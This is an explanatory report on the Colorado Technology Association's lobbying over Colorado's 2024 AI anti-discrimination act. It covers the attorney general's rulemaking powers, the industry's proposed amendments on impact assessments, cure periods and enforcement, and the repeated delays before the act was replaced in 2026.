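# The Colorado Technology Association and the Attorney General's Rulemaking on the Colorado AI Act

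## The 2024 law and the attorney general's call for informal input

The Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) is a 2024 law against discrimination by artificial intelligence systems in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters. Colorado was the first US state to pass a law of this kind. The legislature gave the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, the power to enforce it and to write rules filling in the details. The Colorado Technology Association, the trade group of the state's technology companies, tried to narrow the law, limit the rule-writing power and delay the start. The law's duties were to begin in February 2026 but never took effect, and in May 2026 the legislature replaced the act with SB 26-189, which applies from January 1, 2027.

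### The Colorado Technology Association

The association dates from 1994, according to Built In's *Colorado Technology Association*, a profile on a jobs site. It claims more than 400 members on its web page *Member Connections & Thought Leadership*. The investors listed there include Google, Comcast and Cloudflare, as well as Bank of America, United Airlines and the dialysis company DaVita. The association thus had backers among both the companies that build AI systems and the companies that use them, which is the main distinction in the law. Brittany Morris Saunders became president and chief executive on December 11, 2023, five months before the law passed. She had been head of community affairs at Amazon, according to BizWest's *Colorado Technology Association appoints new CEO* (2023), and before that president of Sewald Hanfling, a Denver consulting firm. The staff list on the Colorado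 Technology Association's *About* page includes Sewald Hanfling as the association's government affairs consultant. By August 2026, the list had no president or chief executive.

The Consumer Technology Association, a separate national group with the same initials, also wrote to Colorado officials, so a document signed "CTA" could come from either organization. Its chief executive asked Governor Jared Polis in May 2025 to support a delay until 2027 (Shapiro, 2025), and the group sent Weiser its views on the replacement law in July 2026. The second letter, *Comments on Rulemaking for The Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), describes the group as North America's largest technology trade association, with more than 1,200 member companies, and as the producer of the electronics show CES.

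### How the law was meant to work

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied its main duties to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision is one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident gets something, or on its cost or terms, in one of eight fields: education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. An AI output counts as a substantial factor if it assists in the decision and could alter the outcome. This fairly low threshold covers any AI-generated recommendation about a person that somebody uses as a basis for the decision, so having a human sign off at the end is not enough to exempt the system.

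The 2024 law required developers and deployers of AI systems to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Algorithmic discrimination is unlawful differential treatment or impact, based on age, race, disability, sex or another protected characteristic, that results from the use of an AI system. Developers are companies that make or substantially modify AI systems, and deployers are companies that use high-risk ones in their business.

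The act mostly required developers to disclose information. They had to tell deployers what a system was for, which uses were harmful, what kinds of data it was trained on, what its limits were and how they had tested it for discrimination. They also had to publish a summary of their high-risk systems and how they managed the risks. If a developer learned that a system had caused discrimination, or probably had, it had 90 days to disclose the risks to the attorney general and to every deployer it knew of. The act did not require developers to disclose trade secrets.

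Most businesses would have been deployers under the law. The National Law Review told employers that they would almost certainly be deployers, particularly in hiring. Suppose a Denver company with 200 employees licenses software that scores job applications, and its recruiters interview only the applicants with high scores. The software is high-risk because its AI-generated score assists in an employment decision and could change the result. The vendor is the developer, and the company is the deployer. If the company altered the software in a way that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination, it would also become a developer.

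Before the first application arrives, the company needs a risk-management program that sets out the principles, processes and staff it will use to find, document and reduce risks of discrimination. How elaborate the program must be depends on the company's size, the nature of the system and the sensitivity of the data. It also depends on published guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The company must then write an impact assessment of the scoring software. The assessment covers the software's purpose, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it, the inputs and outputs, the performance measures, and the monitoring after launch. The company must repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of a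 substantial modification. Much of the information it needs is known only to the vendor that developed the software, which is why the law requires developers to supply so much documentation.

Before making a decision, the company must tell each Colorado applicant that an AI system will play a part in it, and for what purpose. If the company rejects an applicant, it must give the principal reasons, including how much the score contributed and what kind of data the score was based on. The applicant can correct wrong personal data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. If the company's yearly review shows that the software has been unlawfully marking down older applicants, the company has 90 days to notify the attorney general.

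An employer with fewer than 50 full-time employees did not need a risk-management program, an impact assessment or a public statement on its website, provided that it did not train the system on its own data, used it only as the vendor intended and passed on any comparable impact assessment it received from the vendor. It still owed applicants reasonable care, the notices and the appeal.

If Weiser sues the 200-person company, and itKept to everything the act requires of deployers and any additional requirements in the attorney general's rules, there is a rebuttable presumption that it used reasonable care, and Weiser has to show otherwise. A company that did break the law can raise an affirmative defense. It must prove that it discovered and cured the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) or an internal review, and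 that it otherwise complied with a recognized risk-management framework. The company in the older applicants' case above might qualify, since its own review found the fault. The defense would be much harder to prove if a rejected applicant's lawyer had found the fault first.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act. It gave individuals no right to sue under it but did not affect their claims under other laws. A violation counted as an unfair trade practice, with penalties that JD Supra put at up to $20,000 each. Weiser could also demand a deployer's risk-management policy and impact assessments, or a developer's documentation, even if he did not suspect a violation. The summary of the bill as introduced, reprinted in a later text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), describes enforcement by both the attorney general and district attorneys. It also describes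 a first year in which a company would get notice of a violation and, where a cure was possible, 60 days to fix it before any lawsuit. The final act omitted the district attorneys' role and the 60-day period.

### The power to write rules

Section 6-1-1707 of the act is short. It provides that the attorney general "may promulgate rules as necessary" to put the law into effect and enforce it, including rules on six subjects:

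- the documentation that developers give to deployers
- the notices and disclosures that companies owe to consumers, to the public and to the attorney general
- the content of the risk-management program
- the content of impact assessments
- the requirements for the rebuttable presumptions
- the requirements for the affirmative defense, including the process by which the attorney general would recognize other risk-management frameworks

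The word "including" means the rules could cover other subjects, and the word "may" means Weiser could choose whether to adopt any. He had no deadline, but the companies' duties were to start on February 1, 2026, regardless.

With rules, a company would know whether its impact assessment was good enough instead of having to judge for itself. But rules could also make the presumption of reasonable care harder to earn, because a company had to meet both the statute and any requirements the attorney general added. A trade group therefore had good reason to take an interest in the rules before anyone drafted them.

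The Colorado Department of Law, which is the attorney general's office, opened the rulemaking process in September 2024 with *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for Colorado's Anti-Discrimination in AI Act*. The office called SB 24-205 the "Anti-Discrimination in AI Law", or ADAI. The paper describes the steps to a final rule. During pre-rulemaking, before there is a draft, anyone may comment on any aspect of the law. The department then writes proposed rules and publishes them, with a notice of rulemaking, on the Colorado Secretary of State's website. From then on, Colorado's Administrative Procedure Act governs the process. The public can comment on the proposed wording, and the department holds at least one formal hearing before it can adopt final rules. In 2026 the office followed the same process for SB 26-189, filing a draft with a notice of hearing and a statement of the rules' basis, authority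 and purpose (Colorado Attorney General, 2026).

Comments submitted during the formal stage automatically enter the rulemaking record. The Colorado Attorney General's office promised to post comments from the earlier, informal round online, but said only that they "may be added" to the official record, according to its portal, *Colorado Anti-Discrimination in AI law* (2024). To be sure its objection was on the record, a group would have had to submit it again once there was a draft.

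### The promise to revise the law

Polis signed SB 24-205 on May 17, 2024, with misgivings, and urged industry and others to "fine tune the provisions" before it took effect. On June 13, before the department asked for comments, he, Weiser and Senator Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and the bill's principal sponsor, addressed an open letter to innovators, consumers and others interested in AI. Colorado companies had told them that a broad definition of AI, combined with duties to disclose in advance, could make it costly to grow and harder to raise money. The three promised a process to revise the law before February 2026.

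Weiser later summarized their aims in a speech, *Developing a True North for Regulating AI* (Colorado Attorney General, 2024). They wanted to refine the definition of high-risk AI and to focus more on the developers of such systems than on the companies, many of them small, that only deploy them. They wanted to replace up-front disclosure with traditional enforcement, in which the attorney general investigates after the fact. They also wanted to replace the consumer's right of appeal with a right to complain to the attorney general's office and, where relevant, to the Colorado Civil Rights Commission. More generally, they wanted to keep the state welcoming to innovation.

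With these changes, the employer in the example above would no longer have been a main focus of the law and would have had much less paperwork. Its rejected applicants would have appealed to the state instead of to the company. The three officials also wrote that differing state laws would hurt the industry, and that they were open to delaying the act so it could fit with what other states did.

The letter had no legal force and did not change the law's dates or duties. Of the three signatories, only Rodriguez had a vote in the legislature. But the letter put the state's leaders on record in favor of much of what the industry wanted. Six months later, *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (Champoux, 2024), a set of slides for the association and two allied groups, showed the June letter before the proposals.

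### The call for comments

The comment window ran from September 17 to December 30, 2024. In its considerations paper the department invited views on anything in the law, from unclear wording to costs and barriers for new companies. It also set out five principles against which it would weigh what it received. The rules should:

- protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination
- encourage innovation
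- harmonize the law with state, national and international frameworks
- clarify ambiguities
- make compliance efficient and quick

The department did not rank the five. A trade group could cite four of them in favor of lighter or simpler rules, though a consumer group could answer that clear rules also protect the people affected by a decision.

The questions that followed were more specific, and many concerned evidence that companies held and the state did not. On risk frameworks, the Colorado Department of Law asked whether any existing framework properly accounts for the risk of bias and discrimination, and which ones, besides NIST's, it should consider designating for the affirmative defense. The answer had financial consequences for companies, since one that already followed a designated framework would have much of the defense in place. For a deployer's risk-management program, the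 statute lists the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 "or" another recognized framework as guidance. For the affirmative defense, however, it joins the first two with "and", so a company relying on them would seem to need both. The department's summary of the defense mentioned only NIST, though the department did ask generally what in the defense needed clarifying.

The department asked what impact assessments cost, what good they do, and which obstacles an established company can overcome more easily than a newcomer. It also asked whether rules could make the assessments more useful, whether there were standard models it might borrow, and how often companies should have to show their assessments to the attorney general. Other questions concerned deployers that buy software from others. The department wanted to know what they check before using the software, how often they test it for bias, and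 when they should be able to rely on somebody else's checks. If the employer with the scoring software could rely on the vendor's testing, its yearly assessment might be a modest job. Otherwise, it would have to examine a system whose workings it did not know.

The department asked few questions about enforcement. They covered the affirmative defense and examples of enforcement frameworks that work well for AI. Elsewhere in the paper, it asked what additional requirements a developer or deployer should have to meet to earn the presumption of reasonable care, a question that bore directly on lawsuits. It also asked whether the definition of "substantial factor" was clear enough for companies to tell which of their systems the law covered. The department said that none of its questions meant the attorney general leaned toward a particular answer.

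Weiser was less guarded in his speech at a University of Colorado conference on September 17, the day the window opened. He favored what he called the harm principle, under which a regulator asks whether a technology's harm exceeds its benefits, over the precautionary principle, which he associated with the European Union. He doubted that companies should have to make disclosures in advance, noting that the law usually deals with discrimination after the fact. He said the state should not add to existing safeguards if they were enough. He also worried that broad duties on deployers could reach almost every public and private organization, because so much ordinary software now includes AI. He thought duties on developers were more appropriate.

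Weiser did not oppose regulation. In the same speech he recalled the Dutch tax authorities, whose self-learning system led them to wrongly accuse as many as 26,000 parents of benefit fraud. He also cited the advice Colorado and other states had given the US Department of Commerce in 2023, in which they endorsed transparency and testing and saw potential benefits in impact assessments and outside audits for high-risk AI. His model was the Colorado Privacy Act of 2021. His office had consulted at length before writing rules for that law, and had avoided detailed technical requirements. He said his office had used the law's cure period to give companies flexibility. SB 24-205 as signed had no cure period, and Weiser could not add one to the statute.

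This limit on his power explains the most unusual question in the considerations paper: which parts of the law would be better handled by regulations and which by redrafting the legislation. An attorney general can say by rule what an adequate impact assessment contains and can decide which violations are worth pursuing, but he cannot abolish impact assessments, raise the 50-employee threshold or delay the date the duties begin. The law's sponsors had committed to considering amendments in the 2025 session, so the department was collecting comments on a text that might change before it could finish any rules. Weiser told the conference that his office had "a different mandate" from the one it had under the privacy law, and that it was looking at how to refine the act as well as implement it.

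Lobbyists therefore had two places to take their requests. They could ask the department for clearer guidance on, for example, NIST's framework. To remove a duty, they had to persuade the legislature, and could use the comment window at most to win the attorney general's support. Industry groups used both routes in December 2024. On December 20, the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and Colorado Chamber of CommerceSent the legislature's AI Impact Task Force new wording for the statute in *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024). BSA (2024), which represents makers of business software, sent its comments to the department on December 26, four days before the window closed. Legislators had also heard from Consumer Reports, which joined labor, privacy and civil rights groups that autumn in a letter about which parts of the law to protect and which to amend.

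## What the association asked for on risk programs, impact assessments and enforcement

The association put its requests to the legislature's AI Impact Task Force, which Senator Rodriguez chaired. Searches turned up no comment from the association to the attorney general during the 2024 comment period, although it may have filed one. Its fullest statement is a draft dated December 20, 2024, in which the association, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a national trade group for technology companies, proposed new wording for the act clause by clause and gave their reasons. They marked the draft as subject to further changes.

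The slides Champoux prepared for the same meeting separated "key proposals" from "other proposals". The key proposals were narrower definitions and four changes to enforcement: a chance to cure violations, no self-reporting, limits on the attorney general's document requests, and a new channel for consumers' appeals. The other proposals included credit for following recognized risk frameworks, limits on the rule-writing power, and a 2027 effective date.

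### Fewer systems under the law

The act exempted AI systems intended for narrow procedural tasks. The three groups also wanted to exempt systems that "perform a preparatory task to an assessment" relevant to a consequential decision. They said this would clarify the law's scope, but it might also have exempted the application-scoring software in the earlier example, since a vendor could describe scoring as preparation for the recruiter's own assessment. The act's exemptions for spreadsheets, firewalls and similar tools did not apply if the tool was a substantial factor in a consequential decision, but the proposed exemption had no such condition. An employer whose software qualified would have needed no risk-management program, impact assessment or notice to applicants.

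The three groups also wanted to define algorithmic discrimination as a violation of existing anti-discrimination law, because they thought the phrase "unlawful differential treatment or impact" could be vague. They also wanted to exempt every creditor covered by the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, arguing that financial models are already subject to federal oversight and anti-bias requirements. This would have been a large exemption, because lending was one of the eight fields the Colorado act covered.

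### Risk-management programs

Under the act, a company that followed a recognized framework such as NIST's or ISO/IEC 42001 had a good argument that its risk-management program was reasonable, but no guarantee. Weiser could still argue that the program was inadequate for the company's size or the sensitivity of its data.

Under the proposal, the law would have presumed that a high-risk system met the related requirements of the deployer section if it conformed to one of these frameworks, "or parts thereof". The groups explained this in a single sentence, writing that compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar framework would be enough. The presumption would appeal to a company operating in many states, which could run one program everywhere and know in advance that Colorado would accept it.

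The act accepted other recognized frameworks only if they were at least as strict as its own requirements, but the association's proposed sentence had no such condition. It would also have given credit for following part of a framework, without specifying how much. The attorney general's office had asked in September whether any existing framework properly accounts for bias. Under the proposal, a company could have had the presumption even if none did.

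A related proposal would have replaced the rebuttable presumption of reasonable care with a rule that deemed any company meeting the act's requirements to have used reasonable care. Weiser could no longer have argued that such a company had been careless anyway; he would have had to find a requirement it had missed. The three groups described the change as clarifying that a company satisfies the duty by meeting the statute's requirements, but it would have gone further.

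Thirteen labor, consumer and civil rights groups had already asked for the opposite. In a December 10 letter published by the Consumer Federation of America (2024), they urged policymakers to eliminate "unnecessary and overbroad" presumptions and defenses, which in their view let companies escape accountability. The industry draft is dated ten days later, so the letter was not a reply to it.

### Impact assessments

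The three groups proposed that the law require at most one impact assessment a year, instead of one every year plus another after each substantial modification. They considered it unnecessarily burdensome to repeat the work more often than that, or when a system "has not materially changed". The second objection implies dropping the yearly assessment, so that only a modification would require a new one.

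They also wanted fewer changes to count as modifications. Under the act, a deliberate change counted if it created any new reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, while the proposal would have counted it only if it materially increased the *known* risk. The groups preferred "known" as the more definite term. But a company often learns whether a change has made a system more discriminatory by assessing it, so a company that had not checked could have concluded that it did not need to do an assessment.

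Suppose an employer starts using a hiring tool in February 2026, the act's original start date. The tool is modified in April and again in September, and both modifications are large enough to count under either text. It does not change in 2027, and the employer last uses it in 2034.

| | SB 24-205 as enacted | December 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments due in 2026 | 3 | 1 or 2 |
| Assessments due in 2027 | 1 | 0 |
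| Employer must keep the February 2026 assessment until | 2037 | 2029 |

As enacted, the act required one assessment at the start, one after each modification, and a yearly one in 2027. The number for 2026 under the proposal depends on whether the first assessment would count toward the limit of one a year, which the proposal doesn't make clear. The zero for 2027 is based on the groups' stated reason, but the employer would have owed one assessment that year if the yearly duty had stayed in the law alongside the limit.

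The proposal's weak point is its handling of the September modification. The employer would already have done its one assessment for 2026, and nothing would have triggered another in 2027. It might never have had to examine the modified tool, even though it kept using that version until 2034.

The act counted the three-year record-keeping period from the system's "final deployment", while the three groups wanted to count it from the completion of the assessment. They argued that companies continually upgrade and re-release software, which makes the final deployment hard to date and could stretch the period excessively. The point about dating is not very strong, because the act defines "deploy" as "to use", so the final deployment is presumably the last use. The point about length is stronger. Keeping a file for 11 years on an early version of a program is a burden, though probably a small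 one compared with writing the assessment. But under the groups' proposal, an investigator who began looking in 2031 at how the tool had treated applicants over the years could have found that the early assessments no longer existed.

The act already accepted an impact assessment that a company had written for another law, if the assessment was reasonably similar in scope and effect. The groups also wanted this to apply to other documentation, so that companies would not have to prepare similar papers for several states.

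The Consumer Federation of America and its allies asked the state to require broader impact assessments. Companies would have to test whether a system is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure, and whether it risks violating consumer protection and labor laws as well as civil rights laws. A hiring tool that rejected applicants more or less at random might pass a test for discrimination but fail a test for validity.

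### Enforcement

The most important enforcement request was for an opportunity to cure. Before suing, the attorney general would have had to send the company a notice describing the violation and how to fix it, and he could have sued only if the company had not fixed it within 90 days. The groups argued that the new law should encourage compliance instead of punishing companies that act in good faith but miss a technical requirement.

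The association presented its proposed cure period as restoring a provision from earlier versions of the bill, but it was considerably more generous than the one in the Colorado General Assembly's original bill. It gave companies 90 days instead of 60, would not expire as the original provision would have, and did not depend on the attorney general deciding that a cure was possible.

A cure period makes good sense for a missing website statement, but it works less well when a tool has already rejected several hundred people unlawfully. Weiser could perhaps have required a fresh review of their applications, since his notice would have specified the steps needed for a cure. The proposal would also have weakened the act's incentive for companies to find and fix their own violations, because the affirmative defense protected only those that did. A company that waited for the attorney general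 to find the problem could have avoided enforcement by fixing it within the guaranteed 90 days after a notice.

Three further requests concerned how the attorney general would learn of a violation in the first place.

The three groups wanted to end deployers' duty to report algorithmic discrimination they discovered, because it "may be legally problematic" to make a company report itself, "depending on the circumstances", which they did not specify. Developers would also no longer have had to report risks to the attorney general on their own initiative. They would still have had to warn the companies using their systems. If a developer first learned of a risk from a deployer's report, it would have had to warn them only after investigating and confirming the report.

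The groups also wanted the attorney general to have reasonable cause to believe that a company had violated the law before demanding its risk-management policy, impact assessments or technical documentation. The company would have had 90 days to respond, as under the act, plus a new 45-day extension for good cause. The groups compared the reasonable-cause requirement to other regimes in which companies keep records and hand them over once an agency has grounds to investigate. The requirement would have protected companies from open-ended requests, but impact assessments are among the most likely places to find grounds for an investigation.

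The last of these requests concerned the consumer's right of appeal. In its October *AI Impact Task Force Presentation* (2024), TechNet called the right "untenable in its current form" and said it had previously asked for the right to be removed. By December the three groups had settled on a replacement close to what Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had suggested in their June letter. A rejected applicant would learn that an AI system had been a substantial factor in the decision, which system it was, and how to report concerns to the attorney general. His office would have to set up a procedure for reviewing the reports and use them to help decide whether it had reasonable cause to investigate. The groups thought the reports would reveal trends across companies, industries and systems.

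Reports to the attorney general would probably help if enough people sent them, but a report does not get anybody's application reconsidered, as an appeal to a human reviewer might. The applicant would also lose the explanation of the decision, the information about the data behind it and the chance to correct errors, because the proposed list of what a company must provide includes none of them. The groups mentioned only the appeal in their explanation. Consumer Reports' *CR joins allies in explaining what to know about Colorado’s AI law* cites the organization's May 2024 survey of more than 2,000 US adults, in which overwhelming majorities wanted explanations and a right to correct data in AI-driven hiring decisions.

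Each of these changes has some merit, but together they would have left the attorney general heavily dependent on complaints. Companies would not have reported themselves, and he could not have requested their records without reasonable cause. The people complaining would have known little more than the name of the software used in rejecting them. An applicant can rarely tell from a single rejection that a tool scores older people lower, because that usually takes data on many applicants, which the company has.

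### Rules that implement the law but do not add to it

The three groups wanted to limit the attorney general to rules that implement and enforce the act without adding to its requirements. They also wanted to delete the passages that required a company to meet "any additional requirements or obligations" in the rules before it could be presumed to have used reasonable care.

A rule that implements the act can be hard to distinguish from one that adds to it. Suppose Weiser had written a rule requiring every impact assessment of hiring software to compare how often men and women pass the screening. The act required an analysis of foreseeable discrimination risks and listed the content of assessments as a subject for rules, so the comparison looks like a detail of an existing duty. But the act did not mention pass rates, so an employer could have called the comparison a new requirement. The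 proposed wording would have given companies a basis for challenging many such rules in court.

The groups also invoked the nondelegation doctrine, under which a legislature may not give its lawmaking power to anyone else but may let an agency work out the details of a law. They wrote in one note that an open-ended power to add requirements "could be" unconstitutional under Colorado's version of the doctrine, and in another that it "would be". They cited no cases for either claim.

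Colorado's case law better supports "could". The leading decision is the Colorado Supreme Court's *Cottrell v. City & County of Denver* (1981), in which Denver residents challenged the city water board's power to set rates. The court observed that litigants had "frequently invoked but seldom sustained" the doctrine. It asked whether the standards and safeguards in the statute and the agency's own procedures were together enough to prevent "unnecessary and uncontrolled exercise of discretionary power". The board met this test because its rates within the city had to be as low as good service would permit and as uniform as practicable, its meetings were open, and the public could inspect the rates. The court called these protections "adequate, although not optimal".

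SB 24-205 compares well with that. The legislature defined algorithmic discrimination, listed six subjects for rules and described in some detail what risk programs and impact assessments must contain. The attorney general would have had to publish a draft, take comments and hold a hearing, whereas the water board could raise rates without notice or a hearing.

The Colorado Supreme Court's *People v. Lowrie* (1988) is closer still. Colorado's liquor code let a state official write rules "necessary" for regulating alcohol sales, on listed subjects and on "such other matters" as fair and comprehensive administration required. Prosecutors charged a nightclub owner with 54 misdemeanors under those rules, and she argued that the legislature had given away its power to define crimes. The court upheld the delegation. It said that a challenger must prove a statute unconstitutional beyond a reasonable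 doubt and that courts must prefer a reading that makes the statute valid. It also said that delegations backed by criminal penalties deserve closer scrutiny than those backed by civil penalties, the only kind in the AI act. However, the liquor code required rules to be "reasonable and just", words that the AI act's rulemaking section lacked.

The doctrine still has some force in Colorado. In *Amica Life Insurance Company v. Wertz* (2020), the Colorado Supreme Court considered a life insurance policy standard, approved by an interstate commission, that let insurers deny claims for suicide within two years. A Colorado statute allowed this only in the first year, and the court held that the legislature could not give the commission power to override the statute. By the same reasoning, Weiser could not have required impact assessments from the small employers that the act exempted. That would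 have been grounds to strike down such a rule, but not his power to write rules.

The groups' best argument rests on the phrase "any additional requirements or obligations", which suggests duties beyond the statute and has no standard of its own. But the phrase appears only in the conditions a company must meet to earn the presumption, and a court following *Lowrie* would probably read it together with the six listed subjects. No court ruled on the question before the legislature replaced the act. The legislature may have narrowed the power simply because it preferred to write the requirements itself.

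### Other groups' comments

BSA, the business software group, took its views to the attorney general as well as the legislature. An earlier BSA letter on the bill listed Microsoft, Salesforce and Workday among its members. In September, BSA had told the task force that it appreciated the act's focus on high-risk uses and its distinction between developers and deployers, according to BSA's *Perspectives on AI Regulation* (2024). On December 26, six days after the association and its partners had asked the legislature to limit what the rules could do, BSA filed comments offering the attorney general "insights from the enterprise software sector" on his questions. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, filed on the last day of the window and stressed the need for clear guidance, according to SHRM (2025).

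Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, opposed the act's whole approach in a letter to the task force, *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205* (2025). The letter is dated December 17, 2025, but the year is evidently a mistake for 2024, since it refers to the consumer and labor groups' letter as recent. The group argued that Colorado's civil rights laws already apply to decisions made with algorithms, and that the legislature should close any gaps sector by sector. It also warned the task force against extending the act to more companies.

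The consumer and labor groups asked the legislature to close the "many loopholes" in the act's coverage and to let consumers and district attorneys go to court. They also wanted a complete ban on algorithmic discrimination in place of the duty of care, according to *Advocacy groups call on Colorado lawmakers to strengthen the state’s AI Act* (2024), published by EPIC, a privacy group that signed the letter. They asked the legislature to keep the attorney general's rulemaking authority.

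## How the effective date moved and the rulemaking with it

The last edit in the December 2024 draft from the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce would replace every "February 1, 2026" in the act with "February 1, 2027". The three groups gave reasons for most of their other proposals, but for this one they noted only that it would extend the effective date by a year.

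Ten days later the attorney general's comment period ended, 13 months before companies' duties were to begin. A later date would have given Weiser more time to write rules and companies more time to adapt to them. It would also have given the legislature more time to change the act, and while a change seemed likely, Weiser had little reason to write rules for the existing text.

The Attorney General never published a draft rule under SB 24-205. Rulemaking had not begun by May 1, 2026, two weeks before the replacement law, SB 26-189, according to The National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). The draft his office filed that August was for SB 26-189 and a separate chatbot law, according to its web page *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

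### The 2025 session

Morris Saunders, the association's president, sat on the legislative task force that received the draft. The task force's final report showed more disagreement than agreement, according to The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group to address Colorado’s lingering AI law* (2025). Rodriguez did not introduce SB 25-318, a bill to revise the act, until April 28, 2025, about ten days before the session ended.

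The bill would have granted several of the association's requests. It would have delayed the law until 2027, and until 2029 for some small businesses, according to the law firm McDermott's *What's Next After Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025). The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations* reports that the bill would also have narrowed the right of appeal and ended the duty to report risks unprompted. But it would have given companies only seven days to cure a violation, when the association had asked for 90, and many developers and deployers thought the changes did not go far enough.

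At the committee hearing on May 5, Morris Saunders pleaded for a later date and pointed out that Colorado was still the only state with such a law, according to KUNC's *Attempt to tweak Colorado’s first-in-the-nation artificial intelligence law is killed* (2025). Rodriguez sought a two-month delay to allow more time for negotiation, The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. After more objections from the tech industry, he asked the committee to shelve his own bill, which it did by 5 votes to 2.

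In his written statement, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), Weiser called the bill as introduced "inadequate". If the legislature could not substantially fix it in the days remaining, he recommended delaying the 2024 law by one year, the same length of time the association had requested, so that Colorado would avoid "being asked to implement a problematic law".

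Weiser thought deployers could start by disclosing that they used AI in consequential decisions, without having to write costly impact assessments. He thought developers should do any such assessments, and he wanted to exempt young companies with little capital or revenue. Only the legislature could make these changes. He also warned that the duties on deployers would create "a massive enforcement challenge" for his department, because they would apply to many kinds of organizations that were unprepared for them.

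On the same day, Weiser, Polis and four other Democratic politicians wrote to legislators asking for more time. The next night, Representative William Lindstedt tried to attach a delay until January 2027 to an unrelated bill about the attorney general's duties. The bill needed preliminary approval by midnight. Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 law, talked for most of an hour and was still discussing amendments when the deadline passed, according to The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025). She argued that companies had had plenty of time to prepare and that if they got more, "they're going to try to repeal the law".

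The effective date was still February 1, 2026, less than nine months away, and The Sum & Substance expected Weiser to start rulemaking shortly to meet it, but he did not. Richard (2025) reported in *Tech industry outcry stalls Colorado’s AI law as Congress weighs ban* that the association was still asking for a delay "to at least 2027" to allow time to address its "serious concerns with the law". Titone replied that the industry was more interested in getting rid of the law altogether.

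### The August 2025 special session

Polis put the AI act on the agenda of an August 21–27 special session about the state budget. Legislators introduced four competing AI bills, ranging from a rewrite to repeal, and companies and organizations hired roughly 150 lobbyists to influence Rodriguez's bill alone, according to *Colorado's AI Act* (Simon, 2025).

Rodriguez's bill, SB25B-004, began as a 13-page replacement for the act and focused on disclosure. He offered a three-month delay and dropped a requirement that companies list the 20 personal characteristics that most influenced an adverse decision. By Sunday, August 24, he believed he had a deal. It would have simplified the disclosures further, let people correct information about themselves and changed how developers and deployers shared liability, but it had collapsed by Monday morning.

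The dispute was over joint and several liability, under which a court can make any one responsible party pay the full amount. If an employer misused a vendor's hiring software, for instance, the vendor might have had to pay for all the harm. The bill originally protected companies in some circumstances, but Simon reports that Rodriguez removed those protections during the Senate debate. Rodriguez later tried to save the compromise by withdrawing the liability amendment, but it was too late.

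The participants gave different accounts of who broke the deal. Rodriguez told the Senate that consumer groups, educators, labor and business had reached a compromise, and that the tech industry had decided "overnight" that it would rather go back to the 2024 law. Titone said the big tech companies "did not want any liability". BSA's policy director said only that the proposed deal "fell short". Wilson (2025) reported all three accounts in *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state’s AI law*.

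In its *Colorado Chamber Statement on AI Legislation*, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce blamed "certain groups" that wanted a liability system no other state had. The chamber said it and the association had "worked in good faith" to find a compromise with Rodriguez, consumer groups and labor.

Both sides agree that liability was the problem but disagree about whether business had accepted the deal. The chamber was negotiating for small businesses and hospitals as well as tech companies, and early Monday it told its members to ask senators to vote against the bill, according to Colorado Politics' *Tech group lauds move to delay new AI regulation* (2025). This makes it hard to blame the tech industry alone, although tech companies may well have persuaded the chamber to pull out.

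Rodriguez then reduced SB25B-004 to a change of date, replacing each "February 1, 2026" in the act with "June 30, 2026". The association had proposed the same edit in December, with a different date. The Senate passed the bill 29–3 and the House 48–14.

In a statement to Colorado Politics, Morris Saunders thanked Rodriguez for the delay. She said it recognized "the complexity of artificial intelligence" and left time for "practical solutions" that would protect consumers, jobs and the state's competitiveness. The association and the chamber then published a joint article there, *From pause to possibility*. They called the delay an opportunity to "get AI right" by building on existing progress "rather than starting over", and warned that rushed or badly designed rules discourage investment.

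Rodriguez had described the delay as a failure to agree. In his last speech on the bill, he asked whether a company should ever have to answer for an AI system that determines who gets hired, what tenants pay and who gets medical care.

The new date did little to help the rulemaking. Weiser had ten months instead of five, but the legislature planned to reopen the act in a session lasting from January 14 to May 13, 2026. He could write rules in the autumn and risk having to discard them in the spring, or wait for the session to end and have 48 days before companies' duties began. The association's date of February 2027 would have left more than eight months after the session.

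### The governor's working group

In October 2025 Polis convened a new group to negotiate changes to the act. Its members represented AI developers, companies and agencies that use AI, and labor and advocacy groups, according to The Denver Post's *For second time, Gov. Polis convenes group to rewrite Colorado’s AI regulations* (2025). The chamber had proposed a similar format in August. Unlike the 2024 task force, the group included no lawmakers or lobbyists, and it used a professional facilitator. Loren Furman, the chamber's president and a member of the group, said she would support another delay if the members failed to agree.

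The group met behind closed doors and released a framework on March 17, 2026. Polis called the agreement unanimous, but according to Coltrain and Klamann (2026), in *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations*, the association's representative and nearly every other participant voted yes on the basis of "targeted revisions". The members did not necessarily want the same revisions, so they were agreeing more to continue than to a specific text. Morris Saunders said the association looked forward to seeing "this progress reflected in the forthcoming legislation".

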